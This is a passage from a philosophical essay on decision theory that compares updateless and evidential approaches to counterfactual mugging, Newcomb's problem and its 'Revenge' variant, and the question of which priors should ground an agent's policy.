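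Schwarz is more sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind herself. In Nesov's case, though, this ability would help only an agent who had bound herself in advance to pay in any mugging she might face.

### Judging a theory by its own standard

Abram Demski's reply to Leong starts earlier, when the agent is thinking about how to make decisions in general. She can ask which way of deciding has the highest expected value by her current estimate. A way that leads her to pay Omega does better than one that leads her to refuse, so she has a reason to adopt it. She will not change her mind when Omega arrives, because by then she will already be deciding that way.

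An evidential reasoner could instead ask which act will have the highest expected value given what she will know when she chooses. That leads her back to EDT. Demski considers this circular because it defends EDT by EDT's own standard, and one could justify any decision procedure that way.

The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the alternative. Ranking ways of deciding by their expected value before the toss is the standard of an updateless theory, so it is unsurprising that an updateless theory comes out best. Meacham faces the same difficulty when he defends cohesive agents. To those who ask why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial probabilities instead of her current ones, he answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility in the standard way, and that a cohesive agent does what is reasonable by her own theory. He does not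 think either theory can win the argument this way, and would judge them by whether their recommendations seem right.

Leong accepted Demski's argument for muggings that Omega has not yet set up, but asked about one he already faced. Demski answered that any agent in that position was built or evolved, and had to learn enough about the world to believe what Omega tells it, so it may already have settled how to deal with such offers. But Demski also conceded that an agent may refuse a few muggings before it learns better, and that how it treats a single one is "kind of its own business", though it should not go on refusing forever. That is a good reason to become someone who pays, but it is much less help to a person who has not become one and is already holding the $100.

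### Predictors that reward the opposite disposition

Being someone who pays, or who one-boxes, is an advantage only if enough predictors reward it. Schwarz tests this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one, but this demon has tried to detect what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It put a million in the opaque box if it found that she would two-box there, and nothing if she would one-box. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon is right, people who one-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000 and people who two-box get $1,001,000.

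Suppose that an agent will face one of the two problems, with a chance *r* that it is Newcomb's Revenge, and that each predictor is 99% accurate. Her policy for Newcomb's problem then has these values:

$$V_1(\text{one-box}) = 990{,}000\,(1-r)+11{,}000\,r$$

$$V_1(\text{two-box}) = 11{,}000\,(1-r)+991{,}000\,r$$

One-boxing is the better policy only if *r* is just under one half or less. If *r* is 0.6, one-boxing is worth $402,600 and two-boxing is worth $599,000.

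Suppose she turns out to be in Newcomb's problem. An evidential reasoner who judges from the second point takes one box whatever *r* was, because she now knows which predictor she is dealing with. An evidentialist who chooses by policies takes both boxes if *r* was 0.6. So Newcomb's Revenge is a problem for people who one-box because it is a good disposition to have, but it does not affect EDT's own reason for one-boxing.

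Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that functional decision theory does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem. Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by this test, since the demon responds to what the agent would do in another problem. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz does not see why his demon is any less fair than Newcomb's, since both give a million to people with a certain disposition.

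The definition is also awkward for counterfactual mugging. After heads, Omega rewards the agent for what she would have done in a situation she is not in. One can call this fair by treating both sides of the coin as a single problem. But then one could also treat Newcomb's problem and its Revenge as a single problem, where *r* is the chance of facing the Revenge. The one-boxer does worse in that combined problem whenever *r* is above a half.

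No-mega, the predictor that rewards people who would refuse to pay Omega, raises the same issue for the mugging. An agent who updates on Omega's appearance can ignore No-mega, but she should then also update on the coin landing tails, and so she refuses to pay. If she doesn't update, her answer to Omega matters even in worlds where Omega doesn't exist, because No-mega bases its payment on what she would answer. Some readers overlooked this and thought she could forget about No-mega once Omega had appeared, though one of them later recognized the mistake.

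A better reply is that there could equally be a predictor that gives $10,000 to people who *would* pay Omega. Let *n* be the initial chance of meeting No-mega and *y* the chance of meeting this third predictor. Then:

$$V_1(\text{pay})-V_1(\text{refuse}) = 4{,}950\,(1-n-y)+10{,}000\,(y-n)$$

If *n* and *y* are equal, the last term disappears and paying is the better policy again. Whether they are equal depends on what the world is like. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the world resembles Newcomb's problem much more than Newcomb's Revenge, because people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, and seldom reward someone for being untrustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people also care about others, their reputation and doing the right thing, which may already give them enough reason to cooperate. The commenter is probably right that vengeful demons are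 rare. But predictors that pay people for what they would have done after a different coin toss are also rare, and everyday trust is weak evidence about which is more common.

### Which earlier probabilities count

An agent's beliefs at the first point depend on where that point is placed. Meacham considers using the first probabilities the agent ever had, but finds this arbitrary. He prefers what he calls ur-priors, the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentions the initial probabilities of an ideal agent in her situation. For a fair coin, the choice hardly matters, since all of these can give heads a probability of 0.5.

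It matters a great deal when Omega replaces the coin with mathematics. The wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a "logical" version that uses the 10,000th digit of pi, which the agent is assumed not to know offhand. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and would have paid $10,000 if it were odd and the agent would have paid on hearing that it was even. Omega says that it is even. If *q* is her earlier probability that the digit is odd, a policy of paying was worth:

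$$V_1(\text{pay}) = 10{,}000\,q-100\,(1-q)$$

Before Omega spoke, she had no idea whether the digit was odd or even, so *q* was 0.5 and the policy was worth $4,950. She would have committed to it. But an ideal reasoner without any evidence about the world could still calculate pi. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so with the usual ur-priors *q* is 0 and the policy loses $100. The argument that she would have wanted to replace her theory supports paying here, but under a cohesive theory with those ur-priors she should refuse.

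One could exclude mathematical knowledge from the ur-priors, but, as with the large prime number, an agent who sets aside too much of it cannot understand the offer. Dai's proposal does not settle how much she should know, because it does not explain how the "mathematical intuition" it relies on assigns probabilities to mathematical claims.

Demski thinks it is sensible to refuse a counterfactual mugging that depends on the first digit of pi, which the agent has always known to be 3. If the mugging depends on the fifth digit, Demski would not call paying or refusing right or wrong, because that depends on what the agent knew when she settled on her policy.

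This problem can also arise with ordinary coins. If the laws of physics are deterministic, a starting point that included the exact state of the world before the toss would settle how the coin was going to land, and the best policy would then be to refuse. A comment under Dai's post suggests fixing the starting point for an artificial agent by having it do what its creator would have wanted when writing its program. The creator did not know how the coin would land, so the agent pays. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. A human has no such creator to consult, and if she uses her own past beliefs instead, whether she should pay depends on which day's beliefs she uses.
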